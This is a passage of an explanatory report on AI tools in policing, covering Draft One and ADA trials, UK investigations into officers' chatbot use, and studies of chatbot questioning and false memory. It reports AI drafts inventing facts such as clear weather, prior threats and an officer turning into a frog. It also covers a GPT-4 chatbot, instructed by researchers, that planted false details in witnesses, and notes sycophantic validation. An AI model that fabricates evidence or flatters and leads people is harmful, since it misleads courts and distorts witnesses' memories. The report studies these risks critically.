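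It does not rule out a small time saving. Another analysis by the team kept all 755 reports but used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the longest ones. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. The team also compared 6,084 reports from a full year, before and after the tool's introduction, and again found no significant effect.

The tool writes a page in seconds but saves little time. Adams and colleagues suggest that this is because the narrative was never most of the work. An officer also has to make a separate entry for every victim, witness, suspect and piece of property, and many officers already had templates for common incidents. Checking the draft may also take up the time that an officer saves on writing, since replaying a 20-minute recording takes 20 minutes.

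Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached the same conclusion without a randomised trial. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that they used Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief told reporters that it had not saved the time they hoped for. According to EFF, officers had to add visual details themselves, because the camera's audio lacked that information "if they saw something but didn't say it", as the deputy chief put it.

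Other departments report large savings. KQED collected figures from two of them in 2024, and Particle News, a news aggregator, has a more recent figure from Heber City.

| Where | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | 8 minutes per report instead of 23 | Department's averages |
| Campbell, California | About 50 hours across the department in the first month | Officers' estimates |
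| Heber City, Utah | 6 to 8 hours a week | One sergeant's estimate |
| Agencies in Axon's pilot | 22 minutes per report, or 42% | Officers' estimates |
| Manchester, New Hampshire | None detected | Randomised trial with logged times |
| Anchorage, Alaska | None | Department's three-month trial |

The Fort Collins averages amount to a 65% cut, less than the 82% in the testimonial from the same department. The averages may also compare different kinds of incident, since officers could have used Draft One mainly for simple ones.

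Officers' estimates are a poor guide to time saved. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with the Manchester officers. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, says in the RTI podcast that about half of them believed the tool had saved them time, which he takes as wishful thinking. Some of them may have been right, since an average saving of zero could include officers who gained time and others who lost it. But a police chief who hears that staff love the tool and are saving hours should still check the logs.

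The Manchester trial's main weakness is now its age. It tested a product built on a 2024 model, in one department, during the first weeks of use. Today's models write much better, which should reduce editing time, but they don't remove the separate entries for people and property or the extra step added by the suggestion boxes. Adams, quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also cites a 2025 evaluation by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Adams says no independent evaluation so far supports the vendors' claims.

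### Are the reports any better?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether Axon's system produces better reports, which could make it worth buying even if it saves no time. They used 113 pairs of reports, one in each pair written with the system and the other without it, and asked 24 experts with a background in equity and inclusion in law enforcement to score the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

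Reports written with the system scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Each gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033 and p = 0.019). But the paper compares six scores, and neither gain would pass a common correction for that, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. More importantly, accuracy was not among the categories, so the scores don't show how often a transcription error ended up in a draft.

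Adams and others did ask about accuracy. They gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 supervisors from American police departments, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. The supervisors did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated the two kinds about equally overall but gave the AI-assisted reports lower scores for accuracy (p = 0.038). The researchers estimated that this difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

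This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the supervisors scored six qualities, and the accuracy result, like Axon's, would fail a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers add that the AI-assisted reports scored worse on all six, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the scores were independent. They probably aren't, because a supervisor who finds a report unclear is likely to mark it down for usefulness too.

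Both studies also rest on readers' impressions. A supervisor who was not at the scene can judge whether a report seems accurate, but can't know whether the suspect made a threat. The supervisors also found fault with the ordinary reports, and would have approved only about 22% of the reports as they stood, with or without AI.

The independent studies of time, officers' opinions and quality all draw on the same 85 officers in Manchester in 2024. That is very little evidence for a product used by hundreds of departments. It gives good reason to doubt Axon's early claims about time, but it is little help in estimating how often current drafts get an important fact wrong.

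### The frog and the waistband

In January 2026, police in Heber City told a local television station that an AI-drafted report had said an officer turned into a frog. The camera's microphone had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background during a call. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) identifies the software as Draft One. Sergeant Rick Keel said the department had learned the importance of correcting the reports. The department added more review and continued testing.

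The blog calls the frog the safest error the technology can make, which seems right, because any reader knows that people do not turn into frogs. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which somebody shouted, "He's got a gun!", the same kind of mistake would have put that line in the report as part of the incident. Only someone who was in the room, or who replayed the recording, could have corrected it.

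Extra reviewers are good at catching obvious errors, which conflict with common knowledge. Unless they check the recording, they are much worse at catching plausible errors, which conflict only with what happened on that occasion.

SmarterArticles contrasts a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband with one who reached "into" it. Suppose the officers who stop Lee are American and one of them shouts, "He's reaching! Show me your hands!", which fits either word. The choice of word matters because American police may pat down a person they have stopped only if they reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. A hand inside a waistband is much stronger grounds for that suspicion than a hand moving toward it. If an officer had used force, the word could also affect whether the force was found to be justified.

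The audio contains neither word. Lee's hand may be visible in the video, but Draft One does not use the video. The model ought to leave a placeholder for the officer to fill in. If it writes a full sentence instead, it will supply the missing word from patterns in other text.

Axon's product manager told Fortune that the company turns down the model's "creativity dial" so that it embellishes less than ChatGPT. This is probably the setting known as temperature, which controls how much the model varies its choice of words. If a model gives word *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* it uses

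pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible words. Say that the model gives "into" a probability of 0.6 and "toward" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it writes "into" in 60% of drafts. At 0.5, the share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At 0.2 it is 88%, and near zero it is practically 100%. Turning down the dial does suppress unlikely inventions. But if the most likely word is wrong, it makes the model write the wrong word more often.

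The draft then reads: "He reached into his waistband." An officer who remembers the moment clearly may correct this, but one who was frightened and remembers it poorly may accept it. The transcript contains only the shout, so it can't help the officer check the sentence, and a supervisor has no reason to question it.

Advising officers to narrate what they see would not reliably prevent the error either. If the officer shouts "He's going into his waistband!" when Lee's hand has only moved toward it, the draft will repeat the mistake. An officer writing from memory could make the same mistake. Someone has to watch the video to settle what happened, and that works only if the camera captured the movement.

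*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on an old Australian case about a person with a hidden firearm. The draft stated that this person had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. On the recording, according to the officer who reviewed it, the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". The false sentence would not look strange to a prosecutor, and it could well affect a decision on bail or charges. The officer who caught it had the footage at hand and was looking for mistakes, whereas an officer finishing a report at the end of a night shift has less time and less reason to look.

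### Chatbots outside any approved system

Some officers write reports with general chatbots that their agency has never approved. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera video of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then asked it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote in a footnote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage.

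A model given only a sentence and some images is likely to fill in the narrative with whatever usually appears in accounts of such encounters. A typical use-of-force report describes a suspect who resists and an officer who responds in proportion, so the model's draft may make the force sound justified even when it wasn't. Draft One, by contrast, normally starts from a recording of the incident.

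An approved product also leaves a log. The agent's use of ChatGPT was discovered because a camera happened to be recording. An agency can't count the reports that officers write on their own phones, and any names or photographs they upload go to a company that the agency may have no contract with.

This supports giving officers an approved tool, since banning AI altogether may push some of them to use chatbots on their phones. But Draft One now allows something closer to what the agent did. If an officer doesn't select a recording, the model writes the report from a few lines of notes, which Axon does not keep. The log records that this happened, which is an improvement on ChatGPT, but readers of the finished report still have nothing to compare it with. An agency that wants its reports to be based on recordings should leave this option off.

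### Where American use stands in late 2026

Hundreds of American departments now use Draft One, according to Fradella and White. The Denver paper Westword reports that the first was in Frederick, Colorado, and that the state's larger departments in Aurora and Boulder followed. Working practices vary. In Aurora, an officer typically copies the draft into a Word document, edits it there and transfers it to the records system, so most of the editing takes place outside Axon's software.

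In Warren, Michigan, officers in a pilot had to write as little as 10% of a report's narrative themselves. The Daily Press reports that other departments in the state are considering Draft One because they are short of staff. Based on the evidence from Manchester and Anchorage, it may not give them many extra hours on patrol. The Federation of American Scientists argues that local agencies lack the expertise and resources to assess such products. Few are likely to run a trial as careful as Manchester's before they buy.

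Axon now sells a second report-writing product, Form One, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, has said the technology could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *draft one*.

Prosecutors have been more cautious than police chiefs. Jones reports that the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has urged police to be careful. In November 2026, the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about declaring AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). In the RTI podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says that some prosecutors have refused to take cases involving AI-written reports, and that others want to know from the start whether AI was used. Quinn admits that police often adopt a technology first and leave prosecutors to deal with it in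 court.

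## Witness statements and case papers written by a language model

An officer who signs a police report can check a draft against memory, because the report describes what the officer saw and did. A witness statement is someone else's account, although in England and Wales a police officer usually writes it after talking to the witness. It has to represent the witness's voice, much as if the witness were speaking in court, and should contain what the witness saw, heard and felt, in their own words, including any swearing.

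A witness who signs the statement also declares that it is true and risks prosecution for including anything they know to be false. If the defence does not object, a court can hear the statement read aloud instead of calling the witness. So if a language model writes "He pushed me" and Anna signs it, the court may treat the sentence as her evidence without hearing her say "might have". An American police report rarely replaces testimony in this way.

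### From a video call to a signed statement

The most detailed evidence on such statements comes from Hertfordshire, just north of London, where police tried a tool called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. When a case is not urgent, officers there interview the victim by video instead of visiting. A call takes 43 minutes of officer time on average and a visit takes 4 hours and 18 minutes, but that saving comes from the video link, not from ADA.

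The officer tells the victim that AI will transcribe the call and draft the statement. ADA transcribes the audio only after the interview ends, and within a few minutes drafts a witness statement on form MG11, a risk assessment and summaries for whoever takes over the case. The officer corrects the statement and agrees a final version with the victim, who signs it electronically. The statement includes a notice that AI was used.

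Under the force's procedure, officers should keep the victim on the call until the statement is signed. But some officers ended the call after the interview and finished the paperwork alone, so they could not ask the victim about doubtful sentences while editing.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, assessed the first version of ADA for the Open University. They interviewed three officers who had used it, as well as senior officers, technical staff and the developer. They also compared statements and looked at the force's data on call times.

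### Fourteen AI drafts and eight officers' statements

The evaluators ran 14 of ADA's statements and eight by officers through Microsoft Editor, which counts errors and measures how hard a text is to read. ADA's drafts had fewer grammar errors and shorter sentences, but they were harder to read:

| Average per statement | ADA | Officers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.86 | 8.75 | 0.0086 |
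| Wordy phrases | 1.24 | 3.75 | 0.043 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 | 0.016 |
| Characters per word | 4.62 | 4.1 | 0.0001 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 | 0.0061 |

The reading-ease score, devised by Rudolf Flesch in 1948, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

and a score of 60 to 70 counts as plain English. The officers' longer sentences cost them about 8 points. They still finished 10 points ahead because their words were shorter. Working back from the averages, the officers used roughly 1.38 syllables per word and ADA used 1.59.

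A sixth measure, the US school grade a text would suit, showed no difference. After the usual correction for six comparisons, the differences in word length and reading ease remain statistically significant, but the difference in grammar narrowly misses significance. Better grammar is a doubtful advantage in a statement anyway, because people speak ungrammatically and tidying up their speech makes the statement less faithful to their own words.

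The evaluators also used software that classifies writing by its grammatical features. It labelled ADA's drafts as academic prose six times as often as the officers' statements, and never as conversation. In two cases with both an AI and a human version, ADA wrote 15% and 25% of its sentences in the passive voice, while the officers wrote 6% and 4% of theirs that way. This matters in evidence because a sentence such as "the call was disconnected" leaves out who disconnected it.

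Officers who had used the tool noticed the same thing without any software. One found the word "insidious" in a draft and knew that the victim had not said it. A defence barrister could ask the victim in front of a jury what it means. ADA also tended to include every person and place mentioned on the call, including a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence. It grouped similar offences together, so events appeared out of order.

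### What ADA added and what it changed

The force's officers logged errors during development. Some were obvious. Early versions replaced swear words with asterisks, and "Akhilesh Yadav", the name of an Indian politician, appeared in one transcript. The developers fixed such problems quickly, but their code changes caused new ones.

Other entries, such as the invented woman of "average height and brown hair", read like ordinary statements. Another draft described a tall, stocky man with "a known history of violence", which was not in the interview. A third dated a threat to about two weeks earlier, at around 18:00, although the victim had given no time. If the suspect can prove that he was at work at 18:00, an honest victim will appear to have lied.

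The most worrying entry states that the weather was clear and nothing blocked the witness's view. English courts are wary of mistaken identification, so officers routinely ask about the light, the distance and anything in the way. The officer had not asked these questions, and ADA apparently supplied reassuring answers to them. A lawyer who read the statement would think the identification was stronger than it was.

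Hallucinations became rarer as the pilot went on. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird consider small errors and omissions more dangerous, because a busy officer can easily miss them. They printed three passages from ADA's version of one interview beside the officer's version, with identifying details disguised.

| Event | ADA's text | Officer's text |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency call | The man took the phone from her hand and disconnected the call | He knocked the phone out of her hand |
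| The assault | He was "attempting to strangle me" | He put his hands around her neck for a few seconds and did not squeeze |
| What led to it | She had locked her phone and he demanded access | She refused him money, and he tried to take her phone |
| The date | "On a Sunday morning" | Sunday 18 February 2024 |

Taking a phone and ending the call is a deliberate act to stop somebody reaching the police, so a prosecutor or a sentencing judge might well treat it as more serious than knocking the phone away, which could happen in a struggle.

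The passage about the assault may matter even more. Strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, and to prove an attempt, a prosecutor has to show that the man meant to strangle the victim. The officer's text describes what the man did with his hands, whereas ADA's text states what he intended, and a barrister could ask the victim how she knew that.

The evaluators did not quote the recording, so readers can't tell from the table which version is right. The officer may have misheard, or ADA may have picked up a detail that the officer left out. The comparison shows that two fluent statements from one interview can disagree about who did what, and that someone who has only one of them would have no reason to suspect a disagreement.

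### Whose words does the statement contain?

A defender of ADA could fairly reply that statements written by officers are not the witness's own words either. Officers choose what to include, put events in order and add dates. One Hertfordshire officer said that an officer would write the part about the effects of a crime "in a certain way" so that the victim's emotion came across. Most of the words in a traditional statement may be the officer's, with the witness only agreeing to them.

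If an officer wrote "knocked" in a witness's statement, a lawyer can call the officer and ask whether the witness used that word. But nobody can cross-examine a model about why it wrote "took", and the officer who accepted the sentence may not remember noticing the word. The witness then has to defend a word that neither she nor the officer chose.

The drafts will also tend to resemble each other. The officers' statements varied more than ADA's on every measure in the evaluation. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect such tools to produce fewer bad statements and fewer excellent ones. That would help victims whose officer writes poorly, but the similarity between statements would make it harder for a jury to get a sense of the individual person.

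A partial remedy would be to copy the witness's exact sentences from a checked transcript wherever the offence depends on them. Anna's statement would then contain "He might have pushed me, I'm not sure", and a model could still write the less important parts, such as how she came to be at the station. The statement would read less smoothly than ADA's drafts, but that is a minor drawback.

Some victims may object to the tool even if it writes well. The evaluators did not interview any victims. DESIblitz, a British Asian magazine, quotes a rape victim from Kent who asked, "How could you trust it was taking down what has been said?" If victims say less because of the software, their statements will be missing evidence even if it records their words accurately.

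### The added minutes, and who gained

According to DESIblitz, ADA was supposed to save officers an hour a day, but in the force's own data it added about that much to their work. Calls that led to an investigation lasted 6 minutes longer with ADA, and the paperwork afterwards took 48 minutes longer. When no crime was involved, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird give a combined figure of 18.5 extra minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. This average hides a much larger cost for the calls that matter here. About 11% of the calls needed a statement. If those are the calls that led to an investigation, the average is

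0.11 × 54 + 0.89 × 14 ≈ 18.4 minutes

which is almost exactly the published figure. An officer who produced a statement with ADA would then have spent nearly an hour longer on the incident than a colleague without it.

These times come from only a few incidents, and officers were helping to develop the tool while they used it, so a finished product should do better. The evaluators also say longer calls may mean officers were taking more care. But the figures leave out the work of handing earlier versions to the defence and the time officers spent helping to build ADA, which was equivalent to two full-time posts.

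The officers' impressions varied with how well they wrote. An officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" saving and said it was easier to build rapport with a victim without typing notes. Another officer, who normally took three or four pages of notes, needed less than one. Officers who wrote good statements found that correcting a disjointed draft could take longer than starting from scratch.

The officers agreed that only experienced colleagues should use the tool, because a newer officer would not know which questions to ask or what was missing from the draft. But experienced officers often gain the least from it, which makes it hard to decide who should have it. A force might reasonably offer it first to experienced officers with dyslexia, who can judge a draft and still benefit from the tool.

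ADA also changed the interviews. One officer began asking questions in the order the statement would need the answers. Another pointed out that officers who write a statement during the interview notice where to ask for more, whereas ADA's draft arrives after the questions are over. Like Draft One, ADA works only from sound, so officers had to get injuries described aloud. One gave the example of mentioning a bruise, asking the victim how it happened and then adding a leading question, "Is that from the offender?"

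### What a study of version 1 can establish

The force had paused the pilot, so the evaluators worked with test transcripts and a few closed cases instead of live ones. They did not check a sample of statements line by line against the recordings, so the study gives examples of errors but no error rate. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, and ADA's invented details and clumsy style may be much less common today.

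The developers had a second version ready for testing by March 2025. Officers had asked for a page where they could correct the people, places and times before ADA wrote anything. Correcting a name or time then is much easier than finding the error later in finished prose. They also wanted ADA to match the transcript to the points to prove once the officer had chosen the offence. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, a short summary of the study, says version 2 is still in development and should improve the output. The figures above are for version 1.

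### The pause of June 2026

By 2026 other forces were using commercial tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them. In June Alex Murray, head of the new national centre PoliceAI, said that several forces had been told to stop. He said he had intervened in some cases, and he told the Financial Times, in an interview reported by IBTimes UK, that "we need to slow it down a bit". Some headlines went further and described a halt across England and Wales. Murray was not aware of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI.

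Murray wants tools used in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". A jury applies that standard to all the evidence in a case, and it does not translate into an error rate for software. To decide when a paused tool can return to use, PoliceAI will need a countable measure, such as the number of material errors per thousand statements.

PoliceAI is also developing its own tools to prepare and check case files. Police Professional reported in August that pilots would begin in 2026 and a national rollout would follow in 2027. The centre is therefore both promoting this kind of software and deciding whether rival products are safe. It may be stricter with products it did not build, so someone outside the centre should assess both its tools and rival products.

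Software can check whether a case file is complete, for example by flagging an unsigned statement or a missing exhibit. Checking whether the file is accurate is harder. If the signed statement and the case summary both contain "He pushed me", a tool that reads only the file will find no error, even if that is wrong.

### Essex starts with officers' own material

Police in Essex and Kent have been more cautious with Draft One, the Axon product that many American departments use. The Data Ethics Committee (2026) reviewed the project that June and recorded that officers were testing it on simple arrest statements and reviews of digital material. They had not tried it on statements from victims or witnesses, and none of the output went into live cases.

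Arrest statements are a sensible place to start using language models to draft statements. They give an officer's account rather than a member of the public's, and the officer who signs one was present at the arrest, so may remember enough to notice a mistake in the draft.

By June, 82 testers had produced 560 reports. When the force ran Draft One on 20 historic cases, it found no hallucinations, but the drafts left out exhibit references and details about victims and witnesses that nobody had said aloud. Finding no hallucinations in 20 drafts is encouraging but proves little. Even if 14% of all drafts contained a hallucination, a sample of 20 would have none about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every hallucination.

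A major crime team reported a time saving of 90% compared with reviewing the footage manually. The force expects officers to review every report before use, and the 90% saving holds only if they do this without watching the footage. An officer who reads only the text can't reliably find what the draft has left out.

The Data Ethics Committee advised that victim and witness statements would need separate testing and extra safeguards. It also suggested that officers use the tool in alternate months, which might keep up their writing skills and would give the force a running comparison with unaided work. Another suggestion was that an uninvolved officer watch the video for a sample of cases and then assess the reports. Essex was not keeping the AI drafts at the time, though it was working with Axon to change this. It should start keeping them before live use, because otherwise nobody will be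 able to tell the software's errors from the officers'.

### The Derbyshire investigations

In June 2026 Derbyshire police said they had opened a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material" in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties and had made no arrests. The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

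The force has not published details of the detective's alleged conduct. Unnamed sources allege that the detective used a chatbot to slant victim impact statements and case summaries, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. In late August, several rape convictions were still under review, the investigation was continuing and prosecutors had brought no charges.

If the allegation is true, the two kinds of document caused different kinds of harm. A victim impact statement describes how a crime affected someone's life, and a judge uses it mainly to decide the sentence. A slanted case summary can lead a prosecutor to authorise a charge the evidence does not support.

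A second Derbyshire investigation became public in October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, is investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes allegations that the detective used Copilot to make and justify decisions in criminal investigations and to assess risk, and entered sensitive case information into it. The force referred the case to the IOPC on 23 June, and the inquiry began in August. The detective has received a misconduct notice, but the IOPC has made no finding.

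The two cases seem to involve different people. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, a brief item on a news digest, identifies the senior detective as a chief inspector and describes the criminal investigation as a separate incident involving another officer. The alleged conduct also differs. The IOPC case concerns an officer's record of decisions, which defence lawyers can examine for flaws in an investigation. If a chatbot wrote the reasons afterwards, the record would not show what the officer was thinking at the time.

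In May 2025, Derbyshire police approved Copilot for drafting and summarising, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is examining the detective's use from that month until June 2026. It is hard to see how an officer could draft a useful case report without entering operational data, so officers may have been tempted to ignore the rule.

### Mistakes, carelessness and fabrication

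A police force needs different safeguards against a model's mistakes, an officer's carelessness and deliberate fabrication, although news coverage often treats all three as one problem with AI.

| What went wrong | Example | Safeguards that could work | Safeguards likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | ADA's invented clear weather | Testing before use; comparing the draft with the recording | A rule against misuse |
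| An officer was careless | West Midlands Police relying on a football match that never took place | Training; limited access; spot checks by a colleague | A more accurate model, if officers then check less |
| An officer fabricated material | The Derbyshire criminal allegation, if true | Saved prompts and drafts; an independent comparison with the original evidence; criminal penalties | Accuracy tests; any check by the same officer |

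The West Midlands error was careless, since the police did not check a fact that anybody could have looked up. The episode contributed to the chief constable's decision to retire early, according to Police Professional. Murray says that all forces have a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces.

Asking the chatbot to explain its output does not solve any of these problems. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Police Professional, points out that a model may generate its explanation afresh, so the explanation is not a record of how it produced the original text. Investigators need the actual prompts, because a request to summarise an interview and a request to make the summary persuade a prosecutor may produce similar text. The prompt is the best evidence of which one the officer wanted.

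Forces can block chatbots on their own computers. Gloucestershire police dismissed a staff member for repeatedly getting around such restrictions, according to Daily News. But an officer who means to deceive can still use a private phone. The remaining protection is for someone other than the author to compare the document with the interview recording, or to ask the victim about it without the officer present.

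That works better for a witness statement than for a victim impact statement. A victim who reads that her attacker took her phone may correct the statement to say that he knocked it away. She is less likely to object to a moving paragraph about her suffering, even if a detective asked a chatbot to make it as strong as possible.

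## Questioning by chatbots and the contamination of memory

Comparing a witness statement with the interview recording works only if the witness's answers were reliable, and an interviewer's questions can distort them. If somebody leads Anna, the robbery victim in the invented case, to remember a push, she will describe one on the recording. The transcript and the statement will both match the recording, so the comparison will not reveal the problem.

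Contamination is a change in a person's memory or account caused by the way somebody obtained it, not by the event itself. "He pushed me" could also get into Anna's evidence in other ways:

| | What happens | Does Anna believe in the push? | Would the interview recording reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription error | Software drops "might have" | No | Yes |
| Lie | Anna invents the push so that Lee gets a longer sentence | No | Not by itself |
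| Coaching | A friend tells her beforehand to leave out her doubts | Not at first | No |
| Contamination | An interviewer asks how hard he pushed her, and she comes to remember a push | Usually | Only if it includes the questions |

Coaching can turn into contamination if Anna repeats the sentence until she believes it. The definition also covers a witness who privately doubts an interviewer's suggestion but goes along with it because the interviewer seems to know better, which changes her account but not her memory.

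Cross-examination is a poor remedy for contaminated memory, because the witness is sincere and can sound as sure of the false detail as of the true ones. It is better suited to exposing liars, who know the truth and have to keep hiding it.

### Why a good interview starts with an open question

People rebuild an event each time they recall it, and details they learned afterwards can become part of the memory. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* (Milne and May, 2026) ranks this misinformation effect among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used "hit", "bumped", "collided" or "contacted". Witnesses can influence each other in the same way if they talk about what happened.

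A question can therefore supply information as well as ask for it. "How hard did he push you?" assumes he pushed her. "Did he push you?" is better, but it still introduces the idea, and Anna can answer it with a guess. "Tell me everything that happened" doesn't mention a push, so if she then describes one, the idea did not come from the question.

An uninterrupted answer to such a question is called free recall, and the cognitive interview is a set of techniques for getting more information from it. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the place and remember how she felt, then to report everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial. The original version also had witnesses recall events in a different order and from another person's position, but interviewers often leave these steps out. *Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites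 research in which the cognitive interview produced up to 40% more information than a standard police interview, with no loss of accuracy.

Police in England and Wales learn a framework called PEACE, which stands for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. In the "explain" part, the interviewer tells the witness never to guess, to report everything, and to say so if she does not remember something or does not understand a question.

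Officers find this hard to sustain. Interviewers interrupt after two to ten seconds on average, according to research that Minhas and colleagues cite, and a full cognitive interview takes more time than many forces can spare. A chatbot can wait as long as the witness needs and is available at any hour, so there is a reasonable case for trying one.

### Five false details about a robbery

The best-known experiment on what can go wrong is by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. Loftus was one of the team. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, two and a half minutes long, and had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes. They then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

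- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- A third group got the same 25 questions from a scripted chatbot, which did not react to the answers.
- The last group got them from a chatbot run by the language model GPT-4, which commented on the answers.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were dealing with an AI police chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. After another short break, everybody answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". They answered the same questions again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

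| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On average, people in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes misdescribes this figure as the share of people who formed a false memory. The GPT-4 group's average was 3.4 times the control group's and 1.7 times the survey group's (p = 0.0115 for the comparison with the survey). The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so moving the leading questions into a chat window had little detectable effect.

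Within a week the gap had narrowed, with the GPT-4 group accepting only 1.8 times as many false details as the control group, whose errors had almost doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the control and survey groups had become confused about where a detail came from. The test itself may have contributed. One question was whether a robber had a tattoo. None of them did, but someone in the control group could have picked up the tattoo from the first test and "remembered" it in the second.

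The results on confidence are worrying because jurors tend to believe confident witnesses. On the day of the experiment, the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, and it was still significantly more confident a week later. The groups did not differ in their confidence about things that had really happened.

### What the researchers told GPT-4 to do

The chatbot misled people because Chan and colleagues designed it to. On the five misleading questions, they instructed GPT-4 to approve an answer if it matched either the truth or the false detail, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If an answer contradicted the supposed facts, the model was to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". They also encouraged it to confirm events in detail and add its own observations.

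In one exchange, the chatbot asked about a robber "with the tattoo", and the participant was not sure that any robber had one. The chatbot replied that this answer "does not coincide with the records we have" and added that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. Interview trainers would not accept this kind of questioning from a police officer.

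The experiment shows how much harm a badly designed chatbot can do, but it doesn't estimate the harm from a neutral one. It also had no human interviewer for comparison, so an officer reading out the same lines might have done as much damage or more. The most useful comparison is between the two chatbots, which asked the same questions. On average, people accepted 1.34 false details from the one that gave no feedback on their answers and 1.82 from the one that did (p = 0.0395). Some participants may have trusted the "police" over their own memory. That would contaminate their accounts without changing their memories, but a court would still hear the same false evidence.

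A developer could build a milder version of this chatbot by accident. Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, a tendency known as sycophancy, and designers of customer-service chatbots like them to be warm and encouraging. Milne and May report, without giving figures, that in their own ongoing research recall becomes significantly less accurate when an AI system validates and elaborates on people's accounts.

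Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested whether misinformation distorts memory more when it is delivered in conversation. They gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a fifth group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This chatbot too was designed to mislead, and remembering an article is different from remembering a robbery. Even so, the two experiments together give reason not to treat questioning by a chatbot as equivalent to filling in a form.

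### Chatbots that stick to a script

Minhas and colleagues built a chatbot to avoid contaminating memory, using the cognitive interview and the PEACE ground rules. The chatbot, which is not a language model in the modern sense, follows a fixed sequence of questions. It also picks a key word from the person's account and asks about it, for example "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." It can pick an unhelpful word, but it cannot introduce a detail, such as a car, that the person did not mention.

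The researchers showed 127 adults a video of a man harassing a woman at work and had them report it through one of four online tools. These are the average numbers of items per person:

| Tool | Correct | Extra descriptive details | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot with the questionnaire's questions | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
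| Chatbot with follow-up questions | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The chatbot with follow-up questions drew more correct items than the single open question (p = 0.04), but its lead over the other two tools was not significant. It was clearly better at drawing out descriptions, scoring roughly twice as high as the next best tool. The questionnaire drew significantly more incorrect items than the single open question, perhaps because people tend to fill gaps when they answer a list of general questions.

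The company All Turtles paid for the study, and one of the three researchers co-created Spot, a chatbot for reporting harassment. The researchers declared this and registered their plan in advance. A bigger problem for police use is that they excluded 33 people, about a fifth of participants, for misunderstanding the task or typing only one sentence in reply to the first question, which many real witnesses would also do.

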